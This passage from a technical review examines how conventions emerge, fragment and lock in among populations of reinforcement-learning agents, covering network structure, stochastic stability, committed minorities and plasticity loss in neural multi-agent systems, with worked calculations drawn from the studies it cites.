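### Learners with neighbours

Sen and Airiau replaced the fixed rule with reinforcement learning in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007). Each agent learns from its own interactions with randomly selected partners and cannot observe other agents' interactions. Sen and Airiau also studied several social groups and found that two populations that rarely interacted could develop different norms, which is consistent with the two-community calculation.

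Distance alone was a weaker barrier to agreement. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* (2007), placed 225 learners on a 15 × 15 grid whose opposite edges were joined. The agents had to agree on which side of the road to drive, with a reward of 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. They used WoLF-PHC, an algorithm that adjusts an agent's policy in small steps and takes larger ones when the agent is doing badly. Over 50 runs, agents that met only their four adjacent neighbours coordinated sooner than agents that could meet anyone, apparently because each pair met more often and each agent had fewer different behaviours to learn about. The researchers had thought that small neighbourhoods might instead produce different local norms and so delay agreement.

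However, a split population could pass Mukherjee and colleagues' test for success. They considered a norm established once the average payoff reached 3.5, which requires 90% of meetings to match. If the grid held two bands, one driving on the left and the other on the right, and each agent had four neighbours, only 30 of 450 connected pairs would disagree. The average payoff without exploration would then be about 3.67. The published maps of individual policies are more convincing because they show a single norm spreading over the grid.

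In another experiment, the researchers tried to provoke a split using two agents that never learned, in different parts of the grid. One always drove on the left and the other always drove on the right. The researchers expected each to win over the agents around it, but in the two runs they present, all the other agents came to drive on the right, including the neighbours of the agent that drove on the left.

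Later work broadly supports this picture. Airiau, Sen and Villatoro (2014) report in *Emergence of conventions through social learning* that social learning always produced a convention on random, fully connected and ring networks. Zschache (2017) used melioration, a reinforcement learning model with better empirical support as an account of human behaviour, and also found that agents could establish conventions, although network structure affected whether they did. *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method for simulating large populations of reinforcement learners in simple games, which may make larger tests easier to run, though the method alone does not show how often such populations split.

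### Large networks and the last ten per cent

The time agents take to agree depends on the shape of the network as well as its size. *Emergence of social conventions in complex networks* (Delgado, 2002) measured the time until 90% of agents used the same action, with 25 runs for each network and size. One connected pair met at each step, and the agents followed a version of the reward rule that used only the latest meeting.

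| Network | Largest population tested with the reward rule | Growth of the time to 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ring lattice (links to nearby agents only) | 1,000 | About N³ |
| Small-world (a ring with some links redirected at random) | 10,000 | About N log N |
| Scale-free (a few hubs with very many links) | 50,000 | About N log N |
| Fully connected | 50,000 | About N log N |

Going from 100 to 1,000 agents multiplies the total time by about 15 if it grows as N log N and by 1,000 if it grows as N³, so each agent needs about 1.5 times as many meetings in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. When agents instead copied the current majority among their neighbours, populations of up to 100,000 on scale-free and fully connected networks reached 90% agreement in a time roughly proportional to N.

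Delgado attributes the pattern to the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest paths between two agents, which grows in proportion to N on a ring but only with the logarithm of N on the other sparse networks. He inferred the growth rates from simulations and leaves their exact relation to the diameter open. The camps on a ring may explain the N³ rate. An agent at a border has equal numbers of neighbours in each camp, so the border drifts at random. It needs on the order of N² moves to cover a distance of N, and each move takes on the order of N steps because only one pair meets per step, which gives a total on the order of N³ steps.

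The study describes its sparse networks as having the same average number of links, about 12 per agent, but its definition of the ring lattice would give each agent 24. If the simulations followed that definition, the ring was slower despite having more links, which strengthens the conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the 90% criterion, by which scale-free networks looked as efficient as full connection, doesn't show whether the remaining agents ever agree. *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence* (Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen, 2011) found that most agents on scale-free networks agreed fairly quickly but the rest held out almost indefinitely. With populations of 100 agents, about 99% of the scale-free networks generated had not reached full agreement after a million time steps, whether the agents used the reward rule or either of two versions of Q-learning.

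Villatoro and colleagues call the holdouts' behaviour a subconvention, and the agents with neighbours on both sides form its frontier. On ring lattices, subconventions delayed agreement but eventually disappeared. On scale-free networks, they could persist because of "self-reinforcing substructures". One of these, the "claw", has a central agent with several dependents that have little or no other contact with the network. Another, the "caterpillar", is a chain of agents, each with dependents of its own.

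If the centre of a claw has three dependents and one link to the rest of the network, and chooses its partners evenly, three quarters of its meetings are inside the claw. If everyone in the claw prefers B and everyone outside prefers A, B would match in about 69% of the centre's meetings and A in 31%, even at the 25% exploration rate of the Q-learners in the study. The dependents have even less reason to change, because they meet only the centre. This calculation doesn't depend on how many agents are outside the claw, so the claw could keep B in a population of a hundred or a million.

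Claws and caterpillars probably don't account for every failure. The study found them in 74% of networks generated by an established method. If the 99% figure describes the same kind of network, about a quarter of the networks failed to converge without containing either structure.

The convergence theorem does not rule out long-lived subconventions. Delgado applies it to networks, and Shoham and Tennenholtz say that random pairing across the whole population is not essential to their results. But the theorem guarantees agreement only after some finite number of meetings, so a million steps without agreement is consistent with it. An engineer running the system would still reasonably call that population fragmented.

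### How to dissolve a subconvention

Because the network sustains the subconvention, Villatoro and colleagues gave agents ways to change whom they meet and what they see. With rewiring, an agent drops a neighbour after too many failed meetings and links to a new one, which can be a random agent, one that a neighbour recommends, or one that the system picks from all those with the same preference. Letting the system pick generally worked fastest but needs central information. A neighbour's recommendation worked better than a random choice.

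When agents on scale-free networks rewired by following their neighbours' recommendations, the network broke into significantly more disconnected pieces. An agent that replaces every partner who disagrees with it stops having failed meetings, but no one has changed convention. The disagreement no longer reduces reward, but the population as a whole becomes permanently unable to work together.

With observation, an agent occasionally looks at the latest actions of up to ten others and reinforces the majority choice. Observation helped most when agents looked at random parts of the network. Looking at direct neighbours helped much less, because an agent at a frontier between conventions already receives conflicting evidence from them and needs to know what the rest of the population does.

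The combined method uses observation to recognise a frontier or a self-reinforcing substructure, then rewires the agents in it. On ring lattices it was no faster than rewiring alone, but it changed fewer links, sometimes only half as many, when agents had little tolerance for failed meetings. On 25 scale-free networks it reached full agreement and was faster than simple rewiring, but changed more links. The study does not report how many disconnected pieces this method produced, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from agents switching conventions.

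Adding links avoids the risk of cutting the network apart. *From Local to Global Norm Emergence* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes creating new ties between agents step by step, since each tie takes resources. A few ties could be enough, as the claw illustrates. If its centre gains three more outside links, it has four outside neighbours and three dependents, so A becomes its better choice. The dependents then follow, because they have no one else to coordinate with.

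### Dialects

Agents that must invent a language face the same problem with far more possible conventions. In a referential game, a speaker sees an object and sends a symbol, and a listener must pick the object from the symbol alone. The symbols have no meaning at first, so any one-to-one code works if both agents use it. Ten objects and ten symbols allow 3,628,800 such codes, so two groups that learn separately will almost certainly choose different ones.

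In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) trained communities of deep reinforcement learners on games of this kind. When communities came into contact, the outcome depended on how well connected the agents were within and between them. Either the majority's language prevailed or, when the communities were evenly balanced, a new and simpler language emerged. The two-community calculation cannot produce this second outcome because it allows only A and B.

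They also observed a dialect continuum, in which neighbouring communities understood one another better than distant ones. This fragmentation is more gradual than a sharp border between A and B. If two neighbouring codes share six of ten symbols and all objects are equally common, six in ten messages get through, and the problem may be barely noticeable. Agents at opposite ends of the chain may still understand almost nothing of each other's messages. Testing only pairs that already communicate would miss this, which is one reason to pair agents deliberately across groups, as cross-play does.

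### Specialisation or failure

Agents can behave differently without the population being fragmented. In the earlier examples of the parallel maintenance system and the two congested roads, agents do best when they act differently, because their behaviours complement each other. The split on the crowded ring is a failure because the opposing streams of particles are incompatible.

Conventions are harder to judge, because a split can work well within each group and still lower the population's total reward. In the two-community example at very low exploration, each agent earns 8 in a split and 10 in a consensus, so the split loses a fifth of the possible reward. There would be no loss if the communities never met.

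The answer also changes if the communities have different needs. Suppose a match on A gives p to members of the first community and 1 to members of the second, while a match on B gives 1 to the first and p to the second. If each community uses its preferred convention, every agent earns 8p. If everyone adopts A, each member of the first community earns 10p and each member of the second earns 10. When p is below 1.25, even the second community gains from adopting A, so the split is a failure. When p is between 1.25 and about 1.67, adopting A would raise the average reward but leave the second community worse off, so whether to call the split fragmentation depends on whose reward the designer wants to maximise. Above about 1.67, the average is higher in the split, and it seems fair to call that specialisation.

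A harmless split can also become harmful without any agent changing its behaviour. Suppose two groups of warehouse robots have separate conventions for passing one another, and one in ten of each robot's neighbours belongs to the other group. If the operator merges part of the groups' work, raising that share to three in ten, the outcome depends on how much the robots explore. At T = 2, the merger makes the split unstable, so the robots will move to a common convention. At T = 1, the split remains stable, and nearly a third of all meetings now fail.

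## Why a settled convention becomes harder to replace as the population grows

An agent that switches to a better convention alone gains nothing, so a population leaves a worse convention only if enough agents happen to switch at the same time. In the early 1990s, economists worked out how often this happens, using agents much simpler than reinforcement learners.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models agents who usually choose the action with the highest current payoff but occasionally err. An error can be a slip, deliberate exploration, or the choice of a newcomer who does not know the history. Without errors, the population would stay in the first convention it reached, but errors eventually move it out of any convention. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not vanish as the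 error rate approaches zero. With two conventions, the stable one is normally the one that takes more errors to leave.

### Counting the errors

Suppose two agents who meet each receive 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Each of N agents is equally likely to meet any other, and all of them currently choose B. If n agents switch to A by mistake, each remaining agent's average reward would be 2n/(N − 1) from choosing A and (N − 1 − n)/(N − 1) from choosing B. A is therefore better once n exceeds (N − 1)/3.

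In a population of ten, three errors produce an exact tie and a fourth makes A better. If each agent errs independently with probability ε, the chance of at least k errors in one round is

P = Σ C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(N−j), summed from j = k to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j agents out of N. For N = 10, k = 4 and ε = 5%, the first terms are 0.00096 and 0.00006, and the total is about 0.00103, or one round in 970. If agents also switch when the two actions tie, three errors can be enough, which raises the chance to one round in 87.

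| Number of agents (N) | Errors for a tie | Chance per round | Errors that make A better | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 in 87 | 4 | 1 in 970 |
| 40 | 13 | 1 in 24 million | 14 | 1 in 240 million |
| 100 | 33 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 34 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At a million rounds per second, 100 agents would take about 26,000 years on average to reach even the tie. The required share of errors is about a third at every population size, but in large populations the actual share rarely strays far from its average of 5%.

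Leaving A is even harder than leaving B, because seven agents in a population of ten would have to err at the same time, which happens about once in 12 million rounds. The population therefore spends roughly 12,500 times as long in A as in B. With 100 agents, the predicted long-run share of time in A is even larger, but a population that starts in B will not reach A in any realistic time. For this reason, *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) concludes that history largely determines play in large populations whose members meet at random.

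The number of errors depends on N because each agent responds to the whole population. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) studies agents that see only a sample of recent play. With the payoffs above, an agent that sees six past choices prefers A if three of them were A, however large the population is, so limited information can make a convention easier to leave.

### The long-run winner can be the worse convention

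In the example, A is both the better convention and the easier one to reach. In the Stag Hunt, the better convention is harder to reach. With the payoffs given earlier (4 for two stag hunters, 2 for two hare hunters, and 0 and 3 for a mismatch), hunting stags is better only if more than two thirds of the others do so. Among 100 agents, 67 must switch by mistake at the same time to move the population from hares to stags, but only 34 to move it from stags to hares. Hares are therefore the stochastically stable outcome, although everyone would earn twice as much from stags.

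In general, the risk-dominant action wins, meaning the action that does better against a partner equally likely to choose either one. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys the theory and shows that the result also depends on how agents learn. If agents copy whoever earns most and meet partners at random, the outcome with the highest payoff can win instead. Agents that can change location can also reach that outcome by leaving places where others hunt hares, but if some agents cannot move, both conventions may survive in different places. Independent learners cannot copy the highest earner because they do not know what others earn.

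### How a better convention spreads on a ring

Local contact changes how many errors are needed to replace B with A. On a ring where each agent meets only its two neighbours, an agent with one neighbour on each convention earns 2 from A and 1 from B, so two adjacent errors are enough to start a takeover. Each of the two agents has the other as an A neighbour, so both stay with A, and the agents on either side of them switch in the next round. If no further errors occur and everyone updates in every round, A spreads by two agents per round and takes over a ring of 100 in 49 rounds. Even a single error can spread if the neighbours update before the agent switches back.

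At a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one pair of adjacent agents errs in the same round is about 1 in 42 on a ring of ten and 1 in 5 on a ring of 100. The larger ring starts to change sooner because it has more places where change can begin.

Weidenholzer gives the general result for agents with k neighbours on each side. The expected wait for the risk-dominant convention is at most of order ε^−k, which does not depend on N. Leaving that convention takes at least one error for every k + 1 agents, so leaving becomes harder as the ring grows. This is close to healthy stability in the example with A and B, because scattered errors die out but a convention with a higher payoff than A could spread in the same way.

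The wait still depends on how many neighbours each agent has. With five neighbours on each side, A can persist without help from other errors only if five adjacent agents err together. On a ring of 100 agents, this happens in about one round in 34,000.

Sparse contact has opposite effects on conventions with equal and unequal rewards. When the rewards are equal, the border between two conventions drifts at random. If convention A gives a higher reward than convention B, agents at the border choose A, and the border moves steadily into B's territory.

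This process does not always help. On a ring of stag hunters, an agent with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour earns 5 by hunting hares and 4 by hunting stags, so two adjacent hare hunters can convert the whole ring to the worse outcome. Closely connected groups can also block a better convention, as with the subconventions described earlier. If an agent has eight neighbours in a B community and two in an A community, it earns 8 by playing B and 4 by playing A. A would spread into the B community only if a match on A paid more than four times as much as a match on B.

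### Learners with different attitudes to risk

In the examples so far, all agents respond to the same conditions in the same way. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang, 2026) studies a population in which some agents are more willing to take risks than others. Its main example uses the payoffs of the Stag Hunt above. At each step, one randomly chosen agent updates its action, choosing the one it considers best with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε.

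Agents value uncertain payoffs by the risk-seeking formula given earlier for optimistic learners, but β can also be negative, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. An agent prefers to hunt stags when the share of stag hunters is above a threshold τ, which depends on β. This threshold is two thirds for a risk-neutral agent, 2% at β = 2 and 88% at β = −0.5.

Suppose that 30 of 100 agents have β = 2 and the other 70 have β = −0.5. If the first group hunts stags and the second hunts hares, 30% of the population hunts stags. That share is above the first group's threshold and below the second's, so no agent gains by switching. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a polarised state and calculate how many errors it takes to enter or leave it.

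| Change | Fewest errors needed |
|---|---|
| All hares to polarised | 3 |
| Polarised to all hares | 28 |
| All stags to polarised | 13 |
| Polarised to all stags | 58 |

The polarised state is much easier to enter than to leave, so it is the only stochastically stable outcome. Its average payoff is 1.97, slightly below the 2 that agents would get if they all hunted hares and well below the 4 they would get if they all hunted stags. The risk-seeking agents bear the loss, as they average 1.2 each while the others average 2.3.

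In large populations, the polarised state is the long-run outcome if the share p of risk-seeking agents satisfies

2τ₁ < p < 2τ₂ − 1

where τ₁ is the threshold of the risk-seeking group and τ₂ that of the other. The left side follows from comparing error counts. Moving from all hares to the polarised state takes about τ₁N errors and moving back takes about (p − τ₁)N, so the way back is harder if p is more than twice τ₁. The right side makes the same comparison with all stags. Both can hold only if the thresholds differ by more than one half. No network separates the two groups, so the split comes entirely from how agents evaluate risk.

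Mohammadi and colleagues also ask how a designer could make universal stag hunting the long-run outcome by making some agents more risk-seeking. If all 100 agents start out risk-neutral, raising β to 2 for 34 of them is enough. Adding new risk-seeking agents instead of changing existing ones would take 51. Making the changed agents even more risk-seeking cannot make up for changing too few. In large populations, changing between about 4% and 33% of the agents produces the polarised state and leaves the average reward lower than before.

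These figures describe the long run, and the study gives no convergence times. Its formulas suggest that the wait would be enormous. After 34 agents change, they soon hunt stags, but at least 33 of the other 66 must then err together before the rest follow. At a 5% error rate, the chance of this at any given moment is below 10⁻²⁴. Until then the average reward is about 2.01, almost the same as before the intervention. A designer who wants to see the benefit would need to change about 67 agents, since the remaining 33 would then prefer stags without a mass error. (The waiting-time estimate and the figure of 67 are calculations from the published model, not results that Mohammadi and colleagues report.)

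### Committed minorities

Adding agents that always use a new convention can also replace the old one. These agents, called a committed minority or zealots, act like permanent errors, so the replacement does not depend on many errors happening at the same time.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, found a tipping point in coordination games beyond which a finite share of zealots moves the population to large-scale coordination. In other kinds of games, the effect depended on the network, the update rule and how strongly agents favoured actions with higher payoffs. Their agents follow evolutionary update rules and do not learn Q-values.

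*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which 194 participants, divided into ten groups, first established a shared name. Bots promoting another name then joined, making up 15–35% of each group. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the tipping point in experiments and simulations is typically 20–30%. Across different kinds of social change, published estimates range from 3.5% to 40%. Language-model agents also have tipping points, and *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that these depend on which convention the minority is trying to replace.

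Comparable measurements for reinforcement learners are scarce. The earlier experiment with two fixed drivers among 225 learners does not provide one, because the fixed drivers were present from the start, before any convention had formed. A calculation with the softmax equations gives a rough idea of what to expect, although it is not a published result. Suppose that a share c of a large, fully mixed population always chooses A, while the rest are learners who start on B. A match on either convention pays 1, and each learner receives its average reward. If m is a learner's probability of choosing A minus its probability of choosing B, learning can settle only where

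m = tanh[ (c + (1 − c)m) / (2T) ]

As c increases, the solution in which learners mostly choose B eventually disappears, and they move to A.

| Exploration rate (T) | Learners following B before the minority arrives | Minority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| 0.4 | 86% | 4% |

If learners never explored, committed agents would have to make up half the population to replace the convention, or a third if A's payoff were twice B's. The range in the table is similar to that of published estimates, but this does not show that exploration explains why those estimates differ. The required share does not depend on N, so at T = 0.25 it would take about 16 committed agents in a population of 100 and 1,600 in one of 10,000. But on a ring of best-responding agents, a single committed agent is enough to spread a better convention at any N.

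### When errors are correlated or exploration fades

The strikingly long waits above assume that errors are independent and equally likely at all times. Real learners often violate both assumptions.

Correlation between agents' errors makes a convention easier to leave. Suppose 100 agents still err 5% of the time on average, but in one round out of twenty a common disturbance makes every agent choose at random. In the other rounds they err about 2.6% of the time. At least 34 of the 100 will almost certainly choose A in a disturbed round, so best-responding agents will leave B after about twenty rounds instead of 10¹⁹. They also leave A more easily, but that takes 67 simultaneous errors, which happens only about once in 46,000 rounds. Agents that share a neural network could err together in this way.

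A single disturbed round would probably not make Q-learners switch, because they average over past rewards. If everyone on B errs 5% of the time, a learner values B at about 0.95 and A at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have to try A and match six times in a row before it rated A higher. Errors therefore have to be correlated over time as well as between agents, and a committed minority provides both kinds of correlation.

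How often agents err may also depend on the current convention. Weidenholzer discusses a game in which 101 agents need 40 errors to leave the better convention and 60 to leave the safer one, so the safer one should win. But if agents are dissatisfied with the safer convention and err with probability ε there and ε² in the better one, the 40 errors count as 80. That exceeds 60, so the better convention wins. The survey describes this as erring twice as often, but at ε = 5% the difference is twentyfold. On a large ring, the safer convention would still win, because a few adjacent errors can always start its spread.

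An action that is worse than every alternative can still change which convention the population settles on, if one agent trying it makes a different convention the best response for everyone else. Weidenholzer presents this as a weakness of models in which everyone interacts with everyone. Because of this effect, results from two-action games may not hold for learners that have many actions, most of them bad.

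Reducing exploration over time makes a convention harder to leave. In the population of ten, halving the error rate to 2.5% reduces the chance of four simultaneous errors from one round in 970 to one in about 14,000. If the error rate falls too quickly, the chances of escape over all future rounds add up to a finite number, and the population may never leave. To avoid this when escape takes k simultaneous errors, the error rate in round t must fall no faster than about t^(−1/k). On this schedule, a population of ten has to train for 16 times as many rounds to halve its error rate, and a population of 100 for about 17 billion times as many.

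## How neural-network agents lose the ability to adapt

The populations in the previous section keep a worse convention because an agent gains nothing by being the only one to leave it. A neural-network agent can also be rigid because its network may lose plasticity, the capacity to fit new data, after long training. The agent might then keep to an old behaviour even when changing would earn it more reward.

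A table of Q-values stays equally easy to update however long the agent has trained. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the new result. A neural network stores all its estimates in shared weights and adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the error would change with that weight. If the gradients shrink to almost nothing, the estimates barely move even when they are wrong.

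Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem by comparison with a fresh network:

plasticity loss = error of the old network − error of a fresh network

Both errors are measured on a new task, after each network has had the same training on it. Plasticity loss differs from forgetting because a network that has only forgotten a task can learn it again. Changing data is a major cause of plasticity loss. Every reinforcement learner's data changes because its policy affects what it experiences, and other learning agents add to these changes.

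### Dormant neurons

The most common warning sign is a rise in dormant neurons, which *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) documented in single agents. A neuron combines its inputs into one number, applies a function to it, and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. With the popular ReLU function, the activation is zero whenever the combined input is negative. If the combined input is negative on all the data, the neuron contributes nothing and receives no gradient, so training on those data does not change its weights.

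In a layer of H neurons, neuron i has the score

s_i = E|h_i(x)| / [ (1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)| ]

where h_i(x) is its activation for input x and E is the average over a batch of inputs. The neuron counts as dormant if s_i is at or below a threshold τ. The dormancy ratio is the number of dormant neurons divided by the total number of neurons.

Suppose the average activations in a layer of four neurons are 2.7, 0.9, 0.35 and 0.05. Their mean is 1, so these are also the scores. The dormancy ratio is 50% at τ = 0.5, 25% at τ = 0.1 and zero at τ = 0.01. The multi-agent studies below use thresholds from 0.001 to 0.5, so their percentages are not comparable. The scores are also relative, so if one neuron becomes much more active, others can count as dormant even though their output has not changed. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in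 deep reinforcement learning* that the ratio becomes less informative in more complex networks.

### Repeated tasks in MEAL

*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for teams that learn a sequence of tasks. Its main environment is based on the video game Overcooked, in which agents cook and deliver soup in a small shared kitchen. To test plasticity, the researchers used IPPO, with no protection against forgetting, to train a team on ten easy kitchens for 100 million steps each. They repeated the sequence up to ten times. A network that kept its plasticity should learn a kitchen about as well on later visits as on the first.

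| Passes through the ten kitchens | Loss of area under the learning curve | Final reward relative to the first pass | Dormancy ratio (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (baseline) | 1 (baseline) | 40.8% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 0.93 | 42.8% |
| 10 | 20.1% | 0.89 | 50.9% |

The losses are averages over all passes after the first. Performance fell clearly in four of the kitchens and hardly at all in two others. Tomilin and colleagues say the overall decline was notably smaller than in earlier studies of single agents, although their training was much longer. They suspect that separate output layers for each kitchen protected the rest of the network. The earlier studies used different tasks, so the comparison does not show that teams are more robust than single agents.

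Dormancy did not track the decline in learning closely. Most of the decline had occurred by the third pass, when dormancy had risen by only two percentage points. Dormancy then rose another eight points, while learning became only slightly worse.

MEAL also shows that protection against forgetting can itself make a team rigid. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered in earlier tasks:

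(λ/2) Σ_t Σ_i F_t,i (θ_i − θ*_t,i)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ*_t,i its value after task t, F_t,i its importance for that task, and λ the strength of the penalty. Every task adds another term, so the weights become harder to move. A variant called Online EWC multiplies the penalty for earlier tasks by 0.9 with each new task. If all tasks are equally important, its total penalty never exceeds ten tasks' worth. After 10 tasks, EWC scored 1.60 and Online EWC 1.55, where 1 is the best a single agent could do. After 100 tasks, EWC scored 0.23 and Online EWC 1.45, so an experiment that stopped at 10 tasks would not have revealed the problem.

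### Stagnant neurons

A neuron can remain active and still stop learning. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, study value decomposition methods, in which a mixing network combines the agents' individual values during training. For each neuron, they divide the size of its gradient g_i by the size of its incoming weights w_i:

u_i = ‖g_i‖ / (‖w_i‖ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron counts as stagnant if its u_i, averaged over time, is less than a quarter of its layer's average. Because this measure is relative, it cannot detect a layer in which every neuron has slowed down equally.

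In the simplest experiment, two agents trained with QMIX learned five payoff tables in turn and then returned to the first. Their estimates of that table stayed much less accurate than when they first learned it. The gradients had fallen almost to zero, while the weights had grown. QMIX cannot represent every payoff table exactly, but this limit was the same both times, so it does not explain the loss of accuracy.

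Liu and colleagues also used a version of the StarCraft combat benchmark SMACv2 in which the units on both sides changed on a fixed schedule. When teams of five returned to their first task, they did worse than teams with fresh networks and the same training budget. This comparison closely matches the definition of plasticity loss and is probably the clearest multi-agent evidence for it.

To test whether stagnant neurons could be a cause, the researchers created some by altering gradients without changing the network's output. The more they created, the less accurately the network learned a payoff table. This shows that stagnant neurons can impair learning, but it does not prove that they caused the decline in StarCraft. The stagnant neurons were concentrated in the mixing network, so the agents' own networks may still be able to change but receive their learning signal through a network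 that adapts poorly.

### One network for the whole team

In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) used MAPPO to train three simulated drones that shared one policy network. The drones provided mobile coverage after a disaster, while users' movements and demands changed in phases. At a threshold of 0.5, between 14% and 58% of the neurons in the policy network's layers were dormant, and most of them stayed dormant. In one layer of the critic, about 60% were dormant even when the phase never changed, so changing tasks cannot be the only cause.

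A neuron could also be dormant when the network processed one drone's observations but active when it processed another's. Qiu and colleagues define the disagreement rate as the share of neurons that are dormant for at least one drone but not for all. This rate was 5–18% in the policy layers, or about two to six of each layer's 32 neurons. A reset based on one drone's observations could therefore erase a neuron that another drone uses. For a given network, adding agents to the calculation can raise the rate but never lower it, so a higher rate in a larger team would not necessarily mean its network is in worse condition.

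In the first policy layer, about 45% of neurons were dormant but only 17% had negligible gradients, so at least 62% of the dormant neurons were still receiving a useful learning signal.

In *Higher Replay Ratio Empowers Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) increased the number of gradient updates per episode, which tends to worsen plasticity loss in single agents. Their StarCraft agents shared a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and its dormancy still stayed low. In a version without recurrence, dormancy rose and stayed high. Xu and colleagues suggest that recurrence helps because it lets the same observation lead to different outputs, depending on what came before.

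These results are more compatible than they first appear. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*, Qin, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured dormancy on some of the same StarCraft maps and found that it was low in the agents' networks and high in the mixing network.

| Study | Network | Do tasks change? | Threshold | Dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
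| Tomilin and colleagues | Shared policy, not recurrent | Yes | 0.01 | 41%, rising to 51% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Shared policy, not recurrent | Yes | 0.5 | 14–58% |
| Xu and colleagues | Shared agent network, not recurrent | No | 0.001 | Rises and stays high |
| Xu and colleagues | Shared agent network, recurrent | No | 0.001 | Low |
| Qin and colleagues | Agent network, recurrent | No | 0.1 | Low |
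| Qin and colleagues | Mixing network | No | 0.1 | High and rising |

Recurrence seems to reduce dormancy, but the recurrent agents in the table each learned only one task. They might not keep their plasticity through repeated changes.

### Does a larger team lose more plasticity?

Qin and colleagues report that dormancy increases with the number of agents, based on StarCraft maps with 3, 10 and 27 agents. However, these maps also differ in their units and opponents, and the mixing network has more inputs when there are more agents. Their predator-prey tests go from 6 to 18 predators, but also triple the prey and enlarge the grid from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40.

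The same study includes a more controlled experiment on the mixing network, which learns from targets produced by a slower-changing copy of itself. When the researchers updated this copy more often, the targets became less stationary and dormancy rose. Adding learning agents might have a similar effect, but the experiment did not vary the number of agents.

Other agents' exploration could also help or harm plasticity. In single-agent experiments, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that noise helped preserve plasticity in easier tasks but could speed up its loss in harder ones. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's own exploration, meaning how widely its policy spreads its actions, significantly affects how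 much plasticity it loses.

MEAL comes closest to a test of team size. Tomilin and colleagues trained teams of one to five agents with Online EWC in kitchens of the same difficulty. Their forward transfer score compares a team's learning with that of a fresh network, and negative values mean earlier training slowed learning. In easy kitchens, the score fell steadily from −0.08 with one agent to −0.48 with five. In medium kitchens, it fell less steadily, from −0.14 to −0.33.

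These figures are consistent with greater plasticity loss in larger teams, but they do not establish that adding agents reduces plasticity when everything else stays the same. Extra agents also crowd the kitchen, and Online EWC deliberately restricts learning. The score also depends on how well a fresh team does, because it divides the shortfall by one minus the fresh team's average. A shortfall of 0.1 gives a score of −0.2 if the fresh team averages 0.5, and −0.5 if it averages 0.8.

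### From a rigid network to a locked-in convention

The experiments show that some networks become worse at fitting new tasks. This plausibly also locks teams into old conventions, but that is an inference. Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation*, list conventions that become fixed too early among the problems that plasticity research must address in teams, but they offer this as motivation, not as a result. A low win rate after the task changes does not establish the link either, since the team could be playing in a disorganised way instead of keeping to an old plan.

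A team can also be locked in without any loss of plasticity. Tomilin and colleagues often saw one agent do all the cooking while the other wandered around, although they did not count how often. Once the first agent gets enough reward alone, the second has little incentive to learn a useful role.

The same study contains an example of the opposite problem, in which learned behaviour is too easy to overwrite. A single learner worked with eight partners in turn, each with a fixed behaviour. Without protection against forgetting, its performance with earlier partners dropped sharply whenever a new one arrived.

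Training an agent with a fresh network could help show whether rigidity comes from an agent's partners or from its own network. Suppose an agent keeps choosing A after B has improved. If a new agent with the same partners also learns A, the partners' behaviour is enough to explain the lock-in. If the new agent learns B and the old one does not, despite equal experience of both actions, the old network is probably the cause.

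### Resets and plasticity injection

The simplest remedy is to reset part or all of the network to random weights. A more selective method, ReDo, gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so they have no immediate effect on the output. PRIME resets a neuron only if it is dormant and has a negligible gradient, measured on the whole team's data. In the drone task, PRIME raised the average return (excluding the best and worst quarters of results) by 24.9% and reduced the share of dormant neurons from 40–45% to 10–20%.

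Resets help less when a network can still adapt. In Xu and colleagues' recurrent teams, resets made no significant difference at one or four updates per episode, and performance collapsed when the researchers combined them with 16.

Resets can also erase what a team has learned about cooperation. Qin and colleagues prove that two common methods, including ReDo, can change which joint actions a team prefers. Their alternative, ReBorn, redistributes weights from overactive neurons to dormant ones while preserving these preferences.

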